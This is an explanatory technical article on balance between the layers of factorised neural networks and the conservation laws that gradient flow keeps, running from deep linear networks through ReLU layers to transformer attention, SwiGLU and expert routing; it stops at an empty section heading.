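# Balance between the layers of factorised models: conservation laws, recovered solutions and flatness

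## What does it mean for the factors of a matrix product to be balanced?

A factorised model replaces a single trainable quantity with a product of several, called *factors*. The simplest example writes the slope w of a line y = wx as a product of two numbers, w = w_2 w_1. The model can still express only straight lines through the origin, but training now adjusts w_1 and w_2 and changes w only through them. Balance constrains the relative sizes of the factors and, when they are matrices, their directions too. For two numbers, it requires w_2² = w_1².

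Matrix factorisation approximates a target matrix M by a product W_2 W_1. A deep linear network, which is a neural network without the usual nonlinear functions between layers, also uses a product of matrices, mapping an input x to W_L...W_2 W_1 x. Each layer is a matrix W_j with d_j rows and d_{j−1} columns, where d_j is the number of neurons at stage j. The *product matrix* W = W_L...W_1 determines the network's output for every input, and the loss F, which measures the network's error, depends on the factors only through W.

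This looks like a pointless complication, since one matrix could do the same job. Arora, Golowich and colleagues (2018), in *A Convergence Analysis of Gradient Descent for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, grant that linear networks are trivial as far as representation goes, but not in how they train. Gradient descent lowers the loss in repeated steps, each of which subtracts from every weight the step size η times the derivative of the loss with respect to that weight. Gradient flow is the limit of infinitely small steps, in which the weights move continuously: dW_j/dt = −∂F/∂W_j. For w = w_2 w_1, the chain rule gives the derivatives w_2 F'(w) and w_1 F'(w) for w_1 and w_2, so the product moves according to

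dw/dt = −(w_1² + w_2²) F'(w).

A model that trained w directly would have dw/dt = −F'(w). The extra term in brackets makes the dynamics nonlinear even when F is quadratic. This term also depends on how w splits into factors. If w = 4, the split 2 × 2 makes w change 8 times as fast as it would under direct training, and the split 8 × ½ makes it change about 64 times as fast.

Extra linear layers do not change which functions a network can represent, provided no hidden layer is too narrow, so they isolate the effect of depth on training. Arora, Cohen and Hazan (2018), in *On the Optimization of Deep Networks*, used this in a regression on chemical sensor data with 2,565 examples, tuning the step size separately for each depth. With a squared loss, networks of two and three layers trained slightly more slowly than a single layer, but with a fourth-power loss they trained much faster. Wendin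 and Altafini (2025), in their survey *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, give another common reason for studying these networks, which is that they share a non-convex loss and surplus parameters with practical networks but can still be analysed exactly.

Depth can affect which solution training reaches, as well as how quickly it gets there. *The Geometry of the Deep Linear Network* (Menon, 2024) gives the example of matrix completion, where the loss covers only the known entries of a matrix. Infinitely many matrices then fit the data perfectly, and the course of training determines which one is reached.

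### One product, many factorisations

For a fixed nonzero number x, the pairs (w_2, w_1) with w_2 w_1 = x form a hyperbola, which Lindsey and Menon (2025) use as their basic picture in *Regularization Implies Balancedness in the Deep Linear Network*. Every point on the hyperbola gives the same model, and multiplying one factor by a nonzero number while dividing the other by it moves between points. For x = 4, the pairs include (2, 2), (4, 1) and (8, ½), for which the difference w_2² − w_1² is 0, 15 and 63.75. Along one branch of the hyperbola, this difference takes every real value exactly once, so it identifies a point on that branch, which the product alone cannot do.

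With matrices there is much more room. For any invertible matrix P of the right size,

W_{j+1} W_j = (W_{j+1} P^{-1})(P W_j),

so P and its inverse can go between two layers without any effect on the output. P amounts to a change of coordinates in the hidden layer. Wendin and Altafini deduce that no optimal solution is isolated, and that the set of optimal solutions is unbounded and has at least d_1² + ... + d_{L−1}² dimensions. When all the layers are square and the product matrix is invertible, these insertions account for everything: Lindsey and Menon show that they lead from any one factorisation to every other.

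### The imbalance

Every matrix has a singular value decomposition UΣV^T, in which the columns of U and of V are perpendicular unit vectors (the left and right singular vectors) and Σ is diagonal with non-negative entries, the singular values. The matrix sends each right singular vector to the matching left one, scaled by the matching singular value. Its rank is the number of nonzero singular values, and its spectral norm is its largest singular value. Its Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, or equivalently of its squared singular values.

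The *imbalance* between layers j and j+1 is the matrix

D_j = W_{j+1}^T W_{j+1} − W_j W_j^T.

The factors are *balanced* when D_j = 0 for every j from 1 to L−1. (The sign is a convention, and Lindsey and Menon use the opposite one.)

D_j is a symmetric matrix with one row and one column for each neuron in hidden layer j. Row a of W_j holds the incoming weights of neuron a, and column a of W_{j+1} holds its outgoing weights. The a-th diagonal entry of D_j is therefore the squared length of the neuron's outgoing weight vector minus the squared length of its incoming weight vector. The entry in row a and column b is the inner product of the outgoing weight vectors of neurons a and b minus the inner product of their incoming weight vectors.

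Balance removes most of the freedom to insert P, but still allows P to be orthogonal (a rotation or reflection, with P^{-1} = P^T). Inserting an orthogonal P turns D_j into P D_j P^T, so a zero imbalance stays zero. Menon shows by counting dimensions that no other freedom remains when the layers are d × d and the product is invertible. Each hidden layer starts with d² degrees of freedom, the equation D_j = 0 removes d(d+1)/2, and the remaining d(d−1)/2 are those of the orthogonal matrices.

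### What balance forces on the layers

Balanced layers all have the same nonzero singular values. Arora, Cohen and Hazan prove this on the way to their main theorem, and a short version of the argument runs as follows. Keep only the r nonzero singular values of the first layer and write W_1 = U_1 S U_0^T, where S is an r × r diagonal matrix and U_1 and U_0 have perpendicular unit columns. Balance then gives

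W_2^T W_2 = W_1 W_1^T = U_1 S² U_1^T.

The eigenvalues of W_2^T W_2 are always the squared singular values of W_2, and its eigenvectors are right singular vectors of W_2. So W_2 has the same nonzero singular values as W_1, and the columns of U_1, the left singular vectors of the first layer, serve as right singular vectors of the second. In symbols, W_2 = U_2 S U_1^T for some U_2, again with perpendicular unit columns. The same step applied to each following pair of layers yields W_j = U_j S U_{j−1}^T for every j. In the product of all the layers each inner pair U_j^T U_j is an identity matrix and drops out, which leaves

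W = U_L S^L U_0^T.

When the L layers of a factorised model are balanced, each nonzero singular value σ of their product matrix W appears in every layer as σ^(1/L). For example, if the product matrix of a balanced four-layer network has singular values 16 and 1, every layer has singular values 2 and 1.

When two singular values are equal, their singular vectors are not unique, so balance implies only that neighbouring layers' vectors can be chosen to match. Software that decomposes each layer separately may return vectors that differ by a rotation within the shared subspace. If the nonzero singular values are all distinct, the corresponding vectors of neighbouring layers agree up to sign.

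Balanced networks are easy to analyse because the singular vectors of adjacent layers match. An input along one right singular vector of W passes through the whole network without mixing with the other singular directions, and each layer stretches it by the same amount. In effect the network splits into r separate chains of scalars, each a product w_L...w_1 of equal numbers. Every layer also has the same rank as W, so no layer carries directions that never reach the output. Unbalanced layers may carry such directions, because a product's rank can be lower than the ranks of its factors. Balance does not restrict W any further, since any matrix whose rank is at most the smallest layer width has balanced factorisations. The formula W_j = U_j S U_{j−1}^T gives them for any choice of the hidden U_j with perpendicular unit columns.

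Balance implies the weaker condition that all the layers have the same Frobenius norm. The trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of W_{j+1}^T W_{j+1} is the squared Frobenius norm of W_{j+1}, and the trace of W_j W_j^T is the squared Frobenius norm of W_j. If D_j = 0 for every j, these traces are equal for each pair of adjacent layers, so all the layers have the same norm.

### Weaker kinds of balance

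Equal Frobenius norms do not imply balance, even for two layers of size 2 × 2. Menon writes balance for this case as three equations. The first two equate the squared lengths of each hidden neuron's incoming and outgoing weights. The third equates the overlap between the two neurons' incoming weights with the overlap between their outgoing weights. Equality of the Frobenius norms is only the sum of the first two equations.

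The layers W_1 = diag(2, 1) and W_2 = diag(1, 2), where diag lists the diagonal entries of a diagonal matrix, have the same singular values, 2 and 1, and therefore the same Frobenius norm, √5. Yet their imbalance is diag(−3, 3), because the first layer stretches most along one axis and the second along the other. Their product is twice the identity matrix, with singular values 2 and 2, whereas balanced layers with singular values 2 and 1 would have a product with singular values 4 and 1. A balanced factorisation of the same product sets both layers to √2 times the identity.

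*Neuron-wise balance* requires the incoming and outgoing weights of each hidden neuron to have equal squared lengths, which means each D_j has a zero diagonal. It implies equal Frobenius norms, since a zero diagonal gives a zero trace, but it does not constrain the overlaps between different neurons' weights. Let W_2 be the 2 × 2 identity and let both rows of W_1 be (1, 0). Each neuron then has incoming and outgoing weights of length 1, so neuron-wise balance holds. But the two neurons have identical incoming weights and perpendicular outgoing weights, so the off-diagonal entries of the imbalance are −1. The layers also differ in rank, since W_1 has rank 1 and W_2 has rank 2.

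A further condition compares only the largest singular values. Kamber and Parhi (2025), in *Sharpness of Minima in Deep Matrix Factorization*, call factors spectral-norm balanced when their spectral norms are equal, and Frobenius-norm balanced when their Frobenius norms are equal. Full balance implies both, because balanced layers share all their nonzero singular values. Neither implies the other. In one of their examples, the factors diag(√11, 2/3, 1) and diag(√11, 3, 1) have product diag(11, 2, 1). Both spectral norms are √11, but the squared Frobenius norms are about 12.4 and 21. The neuron-wise example above has equal Frobenius norms of √2 but spectral norms of √2 and 1. The meaning of "balanced" therefore needs checking in each theorem. When every hidden layer has a single neuron, as in w = w_2 w_1 or a longer chain of scalars, all four conditions are equivalent, because each D_j is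 then one number, the difference between the two layers' squared norms.

### Where the condition came from, and how to measure it

Linear systems theory had a version of this idea well before deep learning did. Lindsey and Menon trace it to Rudolf Kalman's work on systems with an input u, a hidden state s and an output y, governed by ds/dt = As + Bu and y = Cs. An invertible change of coordinates P in the hidden state replaces the matrices (A, B, C) with (PAP^{-1}, PB, CP^{-1}) without changing the relation between input and output, much as inserting P does in a network. Each such triple is called a *realisation* of that relation. A balanced realisation, as Uwe Helmke studied it, is one with the smallest sum of squared Frobenius norms. Setting the derivative with respect to P to zero gives the condition AA^T + BB^T = A^T A + C^T C. With A = 0, B = W_1 and C = W_2, this is the balance equation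 of a two-layer network, whose balanced factors are also the smallest ones for their product.

Arora, Cohen and Hazan introduced the condition for deep linear networks in 2018, as an assumption about the starting weights. Random starting weights are generally not exactly balanced, and later that year Arora, Golowich and colleagues relaxed the condition to δ-balance, which requires the Frobenius norm of every D_j to be at most δ. Layers that all start as the identity matrix satisfy this with δ = 0. Independent Gaussian weights satisfy it with high probability for any given δ > 0 if their standard deviation is small enough.

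Later papers measure the departure from balance differently. *Depth Improves Training-Time Scaling for Difficult Tasks in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) uses the largest spectral norm among the D_j. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) divides the Frobenius norm of D_j by the sum of the Frobenius norms of its two terms, so rescaling all the weights by the same factor doesn't change the result. Small weights can be nearly balanced on the absolute measure but far from balanced on the relative one. With w_2 = 0.01 and w_1 = 0.03, the imbalance is only −0.0008, but the ratio is 0.8. Gradient flow conserves the imbalance, so if it raises the product to 1, the imbalance is still −0.0008 but the ratio falls to about 0.0004.

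## Why does gradient flow preserve the difference between neighbouring layers?

The gradients of neighbouring factors are closely related, and this relation keeps the imbalance constant. For two scalar factors with w = w_2 w_1, gradient flow gives

dw_1/dt = −w_2 F'(w) and dw_2/dt = −w_1 F'(w).

The square of w_1 changes at the rate 2w_1 dw_1/dt, and the square of w_2 at the rate 2w_2 dw_2/dt. Substituting the two equations above gives the same expression for both:

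d(w_1²)/dt = d(w_2²)/dt = −2 w_1 w_2 F'(w).

The two squares change at the same rate, so w_2² − w_1² keeps its starting value. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, found this law while solving the training dynamics of two-layer linear networks, which split into independent scalar pairs under special starting conditions. Each pair moves along a hyperbola of constant w_2² − w_1² until it meets, at a right angle, the hyperbola on which w_2 w_1 equals the target.

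### The law for matrices

Let G be the matrix of derivatives of F with respect to the entries of the product matrix W, and let G_j be the same for layer W_j. The chain rule gives

G_j = (W_L...W_{j+1})^T G (W_{j−1}...W_1)^T,

where an empty product means the identity. The first bracket holds the layers after layer j, and the last bracket holds the layers before it. Multiplying G_{j+1} on the left by W_{j+1}^T adds layer j+1 to its first bracket. Multiplying G_j on the right by W_j^T adds layer j to its last bracket. Both results are the same matrix, which we can call A:

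W_{j+1}^T G_{j+1} = (W_L...W_{j+1})^T G (W_j...W_1)^T = G_j W_j^T = A.

Since dW_j/dt = −G_j for every layer, the product rule now gives

d(W_{j+1}^T W_{j+1})/dt = −(A + A^T),

d(W_j W_j^T)/dt = −(A + A^T).

The imbalance D_j is the difference between these two matrices, so its derivative is zero. Arora, Cohen and Hazan used this argument in proving their main theorem. Cohen and Razin (2024) write it out in full in *Lecture Notes on Linear Neural Networks*, with the same sign convention as here.

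D_j is symmetric, so a hidden layer with d neurons has d(d+1)/2 separate constants. Lindsey and Menon find it surprising that there are so many. Constants of motion are typical of Hamiltonian systems, such as a frictionless pendulum, whose energy stays constant, whereas gradient flow continually lowers the loss.

The loss and the data appear only inside G, and the proof holds for any G. D_j therefore stays constant for squared error, cross-entropy or any other differentiable loss, on any dataset. Particular combinations of loss and data can add further conserved quantities. *Conservation Laws from Data Symmetry in Neural Networks* (2026) examines this for data that have symmetries. Such symmetries sometimes produce extra conserved quantities with squared error, but generically do not with analytic, non-polynomial losses.

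### What survives a nonlinearity

Most networks apply a nonlinear function φ to each neuron's total input. A common choice is ReLU, φ(h) = max(h, 0), which leaves positive inputs unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. The output then no longer depends on the product matrix alone, so the proof above fails. Du, Hu and Lee (2018), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, prove that with ReLU, the squared length of each neuron's incoming weights minus that of its outgoing weights still stays constant.

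Their proof follows a single neuron on a single training example. Let x be the vector of signals that reach the neuron, u its incoming weights and v its outgoing weights. Its total input is h = u·x, and it sends φ(h)v to the next layer. Let δ be the vector of derivatives of the loss with respect to the next layer's total inputs. The gradients for the two sets of weights are

∂F/∂v = φ(h) δ and ∂F/∂u = (δ·v) φ'(h) x.

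Taking the inner product of each gradient with its own weights gives

v·∂F/∂v = (δ·v) φ(h) and u·∂F/∂u = (δ·v) φ'(h) h.

For ReLU, φ'(h)h = φ(h), because both sides equal h when the neuron is on and zero when it is off. At h = 0 the slope is undefined, but any value chosen for it gives zero when multiplied by h. The two inner products are therefore equal for each training example, and so are their averages, so the squared lengths of u and v change at the same rate. The proof covers every activation with φ'(h)h = φ(h), including the identity and leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small constant instead of setting them to zero. It fails for a sigmoid, which does not satisfy this equation. Du and colleagues suggest that this explains why ReLU networks are easier to optimise than sigmoid ones, though they do not test the idea.

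Each diagonal entry of D_j stays constant, so their sum, which is the difference between the squared Frobenius norms of neighbouring layers, stays constant too. *Neural Mechanics* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2020) shows that if a neuron has a bias (a trainable constant added to its total input), the bias counts as one more incoming weight.

The off-diagonal entries involve two neurons, and these may be on for different examples. Repeating the calculation for neurons a and b, the matrix law would need

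(δ·v_a) φ(h_b) = (δ·v_a) φ'(h_a) h_b.

The left side depends on whether neuron b is on and the right side on whether neuron a is on. The two sides agree if both neurons are on or both are off, but otherwise they generally differ.

A network with one input, fixed at 1, and two ReLU neurons shows the failure. The neurons have incoming weights 1 and −1 and outgoing weights 1 and 1. Only the first neuron is active, so gradient flow changes only its weights. If the target output is 4, both grow from 1 to 2. The diagonal entries of the imbalance stay at zero, but the off-diagonal entry grows from 1·1 − 1·(−1) = 2 to 2·1 − 2·(−1) = 4.

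*Training invariances and the low-rank phenomenon* (Le and Jegelka, 2022) shows that the matrix law holds for groups of neurons that stay active on every training example but can fail for a whole ReLU layer. The matrix law also holds in a partly nonlinear network wherever two consecutive layers have no activation between them. Du and colleagues prove this by treating everything before the pair as a fixed input and everything after it as part of the loss.

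Convolutional layers reuse a small set of weights, called a filter, at many positions in an image. Du and colleagues show that the difference between neighbouring layers' squared norms still stays constant, provided each shared weight is counted once. A filter with three weights applied at 100 positions contributes three squares to the norm, not 300. The difference stays constant because a neuron's total input is linear in the layer's weights. The sum of each weight times its derivative therefore equals the sum of each neuron's total input times its derivative, however many connections share a weight. The condition φ'(h)h = φ(h) then makes this sum equal for the two layers. Missing connections add nothing to the sum, so the law also holds for sparse layers.

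The law for single neurons does not always hold when neurons share a filter, because changing one neuron's incoming weights also changes those of the others.

### The link with rescaling symmetry

These laws have a common geometric origin. Replacing (w_1, w_2) with (c w_1, w_2/c) leaves the product unchanged for every nonzero c. As c moves away from 1, the weights set off in the direction (w_1, −w_2) while the loss stays the same. A gradient is orthogonal to any direction in which its function does not change, so

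w_1 ∂F/∂w_1 − w_2 ∂F/∂w_2 = 0.

Gradient flow moves the weights along the negative gradient, so their velocity is orthogonal to the same direction:

w_1 dw_1/dt − w_2 dw_2/dt = 0.

The left side is half the rate of change of w_1² − w_2². Kunin and colleagues apply the same argument to the incoming and outgoing weights of a ReLU neuron, which can be rescaled in the same way as long as c is positive.

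Under gradient flow, some continuous symmetries have no conserved quantity. Saxe and colleagues are therefore not quite right to attribute the scalar law to Noether's theorem, which says that every continuous symmetry of a suitable mechanical system has its own conserved quantity. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (Nguyen and Montúfar, 2026) works out the exact relation. A symmetry always supplies a direction orthogonal to the loss gradient at each point in weight space. It yields a conserved quantity if those directions are the gradient of some function, as (w_1, −w_2) is the gradient of ½(w_1² − w_2²).

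For matrices, the symmetry is that P and its inverse can be inserted between two layers. Taking P = I + εS with ε small changes W_j in the direction S W_j and W_{j+1} in the direction −W_{j+1} S. If S is symmetric, these directions form the gradient of −½ trace(S D_j), so trace(S D_j) stays constant. Since this holds for every symmetric S, every entry of D_j stays constant. If S is antisymmetric (S^T = −S), P is a small rotation and trace(S D_j) is zero whatever the weights are, so the symmetry gives no further conserved quantity. *Symmetries, flat minima, and the conserved quantities of gradient flow* (2022) also notes this gap between symmetries and conserved quantities. In Nguyen and Montúfar's example, a network with two 2 × 2 layers has four independent continuous symmetries but only three conserved quantities, and the rotation accounts for the difference.

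ReLU leaves far fewer choices of P. If an invertible matrix A is inserted before the activation, another matrix must undo its effect afterwards, which requires an invertible B with ReLU(Ax) = B ReLU(x) for every x. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) shows that A and B must then be the same matrix, a permutation of the neurons combined with a positive rescaling of each. *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries* (2023) gives a short proof. An input of −1 at one neuron and 0 elsewhere makes the right side zero, so A cannot have negative entries. Changing the −1 to +1 then shows that A = B. No row of A can have two positive entries p and q, because inputs of −q and p at those positions would give 0 on the left side but pq on the right.

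In a two-layer ReLU network, permutations of the neurons are discrete, so the only continuous freedom is one scale per neuron, which corresponds to a diagonal S. *Symmetry Breaking at the Edge of Stability via Central Flow Analysis* (2026) states that matrix factorisation has a conservation law for every symmetric S, while a two-layer ReLU network has laws only for diagonal S, and that the diagonal laws form a complete set for that network.

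Deeper ReLU networks can have other continuous symmetries, but these need not add conservation laws. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) describes one that exists for some settings of the weights. It shifts a first-layer neuron's bias by t and cancels the effect by subtracting t times the neuron's outgoing weights from the next layer's biases. For this symmetry to give a conserved quantity, the quantity's derivative with respect to one of those next-layer biases would have to be −w, where w is the matching outgoing weight, and its derivative with respect to w would have to be zero. No smooth function has both derivatives, because its mixed second derivatives would differ.

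### Constant does not mean small

Du and colleagues prove that gradient flow cannot reduce the imbalance between layers. If the weights start small, so does their imbalance, and it becomes negligible by comparison as the weights grow. Cohen and Razin describe it this way too. Readers can easily misread Du and colleagues' paper as claiming that training removes imbalance, because its subtitle is "Layers are Automatically Balanced" and its abstract states that, from small initial weights, gradient flow "automatically balances the magnitudes of all layers".

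For two scalars, the law fixes where training ends. If D = w_2² − w_1² and the final product is p, then

w_1² + w_2² = √(D² + 4p²),

because (w_1² + w_2²)² = (w_2² − w_1²)² + 4w_1²w_2². Adding and subtracting D gives the two squares:

w_2² = ½(√(D² + 4p²) + D) and w_1² = ½(√(D² + 4p²) − D).

The table applies these formulas to three starting points.

| Start (w_1, w_2) | Target product | w_2² − w_1² throughout | End (w_1, w_2) | w_2/w_1 at start | w_2/w_1 at end |
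|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.2) | 4 | 0.03 | (1.996, 2.004) | 2 | 1.004 |
| (0.1, 5) | 4 | 24.99 | (0.790, 5.061) | 50 | 6.40 |
| (5, 5.1) | 0.01 | 1.01 | (0.00995, 1.005) | 1.02 | 101 |

From (0.1, 0.2), training ends with almost equal factors, but their squares still differ by 0.03. From (0.1, 5), the large factor barely moves, while the small one grows until the product reaches 4. The factors are then closer than before, but still far from equal. The third start has nearly equal factors and a small target, so the weights have to shrink. The difference between their squares stays at 1.01, which is small compared with the initial squares of about 25 but makes up almost all of the larger final square, and one factor ends up 101 times the size of the other. Any loss that falls steadily as w approaches the target gives the same end points, though the speed differs.

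With a finite target, the ratio stops short of 1 unless D is zero. For nonzero D, it can tend to 1 only if the weights grow without limit. *Gradient descent aligns the layers of deep linear networks* (Ji and Telgarsky, 2018) studies such growth in a deep linear network that sorts examples into two classes that a linear rule can separate perfectly. Making correct outputs larger always lowers the logistic loss, so no finite weights minimise it. The paper proves that, from suitable starting weights, the Frobenius norm of every layer tends to infinity. Since the differences between the squared norms stay constant, the ratios tend to 1.

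Random initialisation can leave layers close to neuron-wise balance but far from full balance. Du and colleagues point out that common random initialisations give small differences in squared norm. In two independent 1,000 × 1,000 layers with Gaussian entries of variance 1/1,000, each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights have squared lengths close to 1, which typically differ by about 0.06. But D_j also has nearly a million off-diagonal entries, each typically about 0.04 in size, which bring its Frobenius norm to about 45, roughly the same as that of W_j W_j^T.

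### Training with and without a balancing penalty

Before 2018, proofs that gradient descent can factorise a matrix often relied on an added penalty. Without one, the worry was that one factor might grow indefinitely while the other shrank, with no change in the product. In the notation used here, the penalised loss is

½‖W_2 W_1 − M‖_F² + ⅛‖D_1‖_F²,

where M is the target matrix and ‖·‖_F is the Frobenius norm. For two scalars, the penalty changes the law to

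dD/dt = −(w_1² + w_2²) D,

so the imbalance now decays towards zero. Near a balanced solution with product 4, it decays at a rate of about 8 per unit of time.

Du and colleagues ran gradient descent with and without the penalty for 10,000 epochs from random starting weights. Without the penalty, it still reached a global minimum, at a competitive speed. The conservation law helps explain why the penalty is unnecessary. In the scalar case, w_1² + w_2² = √(D² + 4p²), where D is constant and p is the product of the factors, so the factors stay bounded as long as their product does. Du and colleagues extend this reasoning to gradient descent on matrices with shrinking step sizes.

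They also plotted the ratio of the two factors' norms, reported that it stayed constant, and concluded that "the unbalancedness does not occur at all". This plot does not test the law directly, because the law keeps the difference between the squared norms constant, not their ratio. The difference and the ratio can both stay constant only if the norms are equal or have stopped changing.

A second experiment in the same paper tracks both the ratio and the difference between layers' squared norms in a three-layer ReLU network trained on 1,000 data points. In one run, every weight started with variance 0.0001. Because the layers differ in size, their squared norms started at about 10, 1 and 0.1. After 10,000 iterations they were 55.50, 45.65 and 45.46. The ratio between the first two layers had fallen from about 10 to 1.22, while their difference had changed only from about 9 to 9.85. Between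 the second and third layers, the ratio had fallen from about 10 to 1.004, and the difference from about 0.9 to 0.19. Exact gradient flow would have left both differences unchanged, but the experiment used small finite steps, which conserve them only approximately.

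## Which architectures and training rules have such conservation laws?

Linear networks conserve the whole imbalance matrix, while ReLU networks conserve only its diagonal. To determine whether anything else stays constant, or what happens in a transformer, we need a definition that does not depend on a particular formula. In *Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow*, Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2023) define a conservation law of an architecture as a function h of the weights that stays constant along gradient flow from every starting point and on every dataset.

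The second condition matters most. On a single fixed dataset, a network with N weights has N − 1 independent conserved functions near any point where the gradient is nonzero, because each trajectory is a curve and it takes N − 1 equations to define one. Those functions only describe the trajectories, and finding them would require solving the training problem first.

### Counting the laws

Under gradient flow on the loss F, a function h of the weights changes at the rate −∇h·∇F. A differentiable h is therefore a conservation law exactly when, at every setting of the weights, ∇h is orthogonal to the loss gradient for every possible dataset. For a linear network with squared error, these loss gradients span the same space as the gradients of the product matrix's entries, so the condition can be checked without using the loss or the data. For h = w_2² − w_1², the condition is the same orthogonality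 that followed from rescaling symmetry.

If h is a conservation law, so is h², but it adds no new constraint. Marcotte and colleagues therefore call laws independent only if their gradients are linearly independent. Each law's gradient must be orthogonal to the loss gradients, so if the loss gradients span k of the N parameter dimensions, there are at most N − k independent laws.

There may be fewer independent laws. Suppose the weights move a short way along one gradient field, then along another, then back along the first and back along the second. These four moves generally do not return the weights to their starting point, and the remaining displacement points along the *Lie bracket* of the two fields, which may lie outside the span of the gradients. Since h stays constant during each move, its gradient must also be orthogonal to the bracket. Adding brackets, and brackets of brackets,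 to the span until no new direction appears gives a space of dimension k'. Marcotte and colleagues prove that there are exactly N − k' independent laws near any point where k' is locally constant.

Two invertible 2 × 2 layers have eight weights. The four entries of their product have independent gradients, which alone would allow four laws. The Lie brackets of these gradients add one dimension. They rotate the output side of W_2 and the input side of W_1, which changes neither W_2^T W_2 nor W_1 W_1^T. That leaves 8 − 5 = 3 laws, one for each distinct entry of D_1. With a ReLU between the layers, different inputs switch the two neurons on and off separately, so the gradients span six dimensions. The brackets add no more, which leaves 8 − 6 = 2 laws, one for each diagonal entry of D_1.

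Marcotte and colleagues proved that the known laws are complete for two-layer linear networks, provided the two layers stacked together have full rank, and for two-layer ReLU networks without biases, provided no two neurons switch on at the same boundary. For deeper networks, they counted the laws by computer on small examples and found no new ones, but left a general proof open.

A linear network with r hidden neurons has r(r+1)/2 independent conservation laws as long as r is at most the number of inputs plus outputs. When r is larger, the entries of D_1 depend on one another, so there are fewer independent laws. For example, a network with one input, one output and ten hidden neurons has 55 distinct entries in D_1 but only 19 independent laws, because the rank of D_1 cannot exceed 2.

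The proof does not cover cross-entropy with several classes, because the derivatives of this loss with respect to the network's outputs always sum to zero. This restriction creates an extra conservation law, under which the sum of the rows of the last layer stays constant.

### Why descent leaves so much unchanged

Lindsey and Menon explain the surprising number of constants with a *moment map*, the construction that produces momentum and angular momentum in mechanics. For two complex factors, for example, multiplying w_1 by e^{iθ} and w_2 by e^{−iθ} changes neither the product nor the size of either factor. In a mechanical system with this symmetry, the conserved momentum would be ½(|w_1|² − |w_2|²), up to sign.

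This momentum stays constant under gradient flow, even though gradient flow is not a mechanical system of that kind. The momentum's gradient is (w_1, −w_2), the direction of a real rescaling (c w_1, w_2/c), and the loss gradient has no component in that direction. For complex matrices, every rotation of a hidden layer has a corresponding stretch of this kind, which gives one constant. The moment map collects these constants, which together make up −D_j. The result for real matrices follows from the complex case.

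At each point in weight space, the directions split into those that change the factorisation while keeping the product fixed, and those orthogonal to them. Gradient flow lowers the loss by moving only in the orthogonal directions. To first order, the imbalance D_j changes only with movement in the directions that keep the product fixed, so gradient flow can lower the loss by any amount without changing D_j.

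The moment map also lets us interpret the imbalance as the rate at which half the sum of squared weights changes when we scale one factor up and its neighbour down, keeping their product fixed. For example, if w_1 = 1 and w_2 = 4, raising w_1 by 1% and lowering w_2 by about 1% changes half the sum of squares by about 0.01 × (1 − 16) = −0.15.

### Attention heads

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, also contain products of matrices. An attention head gives each pair of tokens (pieces of text), with row vectors x_p and x_q, the score x_p Q K^T x_q^T. The query matrix Q and the key matrix K each have d_h columns, the head dimension. A softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the head outputs the weighted average of the vectors x_q V O^T.

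Q and K affect the output only through QK^T, so they are two factors of a product, with W_2 = Q and W_1 = K^T. The matrix law for linear layers therefore applies to them directly, and their imbalance,

D_1 = Q^T Q − K^T K,

stays constant. By the same argument, so does V^T V − O^T O. With d_h = 64, each matrix holds 2,080 constants. Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025), in *Transformative or Conservative?*, proved that a single head has no other laws. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Conservation Laws for Modern Neural Architectures*, extended the proof to several heads: each keeps its own two matrices, and no further law links them.

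Attention needs some way to encode word order. The original transformer adds a fixed vector for each position to the input, which does not change the conservation laws because they hold for any input. Most recent language models instead use rotary encoding, which splits the columns of Q and K into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. The score becomes x_p Q R_{p−q} K^T x_q^T, where R_{p−q} contains the rotations. Inserting a matrix P and its inverse between Q and K now leaves the scores unchanged only if P commutes with every rotation, so P can only rotate and uniformly rescale each pair of columns.

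Tran and colleagues prove that the only query-key laws that survive rotary encoding are the differences in squared Frobenius norm between matching column pairs of Q and K. A head of dimension 64 keeps 32 of its 2,080 constants. In a head of dimension 2, Q^T Q − K^T K has three distinct entries, and rotary encoding preserves only the sum of the two diagonal ones. Rotary encoding does not affect the law for V and O.

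### Activations, gates and expert routing

Transformers apply small two-layer networks to each token between attention layers. Many of these networks use GELU or SiLU, which are smooth relatives of ReLU. Tran and colleagues prove that two-layer networks with these activations have no conservation laws except constant functions.

SiLU, z/(1 + e^{−z}), lacks a conservation law because it fixes β at 1 in the Swish function z/(1 + e^{−βz}). Głuch and Urbanke (2021), in *Noether*, consider networks that train a separate β for each neuron. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by c can then be offset by dividing both β and the outgoing weights by c, so the squared length of the incoming weights, minus that of the outgoing weights, minus β², stays constant. When β is fixed, rescaling the outgoing weights alone cannot offset the change.

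For activations that raise positive inputs to the power p, the quantity ‖W_j‖_F² − p‖W_{j+1}‖_F² stays constant. Głuch and Urbanke trained a network with squaring activations in two successive layers on 1,000 images of handwritten Japanese characters. As the law predicts, the squared norm of the weight matrix before the two activations changed four times as much as that of the matrix after them.

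SwiGLU, now common in language models, restores a conservation law by adding a linear branch. It computes A(SiLU(Bx) ⊙ Cx), where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. For each hidden unit, the squared length of its column in A minus that of its row in C stays constant. No conservation law involves B, because B acts only through SiLU.

Mixture-of-experts models contain many such networks, called experts, and a routing matrix that scores them for each token. With softmax routing, each expert keeps its own SwiGLU laws. The sum of the routing matrix's rows also stays constant, because adding the same vector to every row does not change the softmax. Tran and colleagues prove that these are the only conservation laws, whether the model runs every expert or only the k highest-scoring ones, for k above 1.

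They give the same list for routers that replace the softmax with sigmoids divided by their sum, but the sum of the router's rows is not generally conserved in that case. With two experts scoring 0 and 2, the first receives a weight of 0.36. Adding 2 to both scores raises that weight to 0.47, so the shift is no longer a symmetry. The derivatives of the first expert's weight with respect to the two scores add up to a multiple of σ(s_2) − σ(s_1), where σ is the sigmoid and s_1 and s_2 are the scores, so the sum of the rows generally drifts even under exact gradient flow.

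### Residual connections and normalisation

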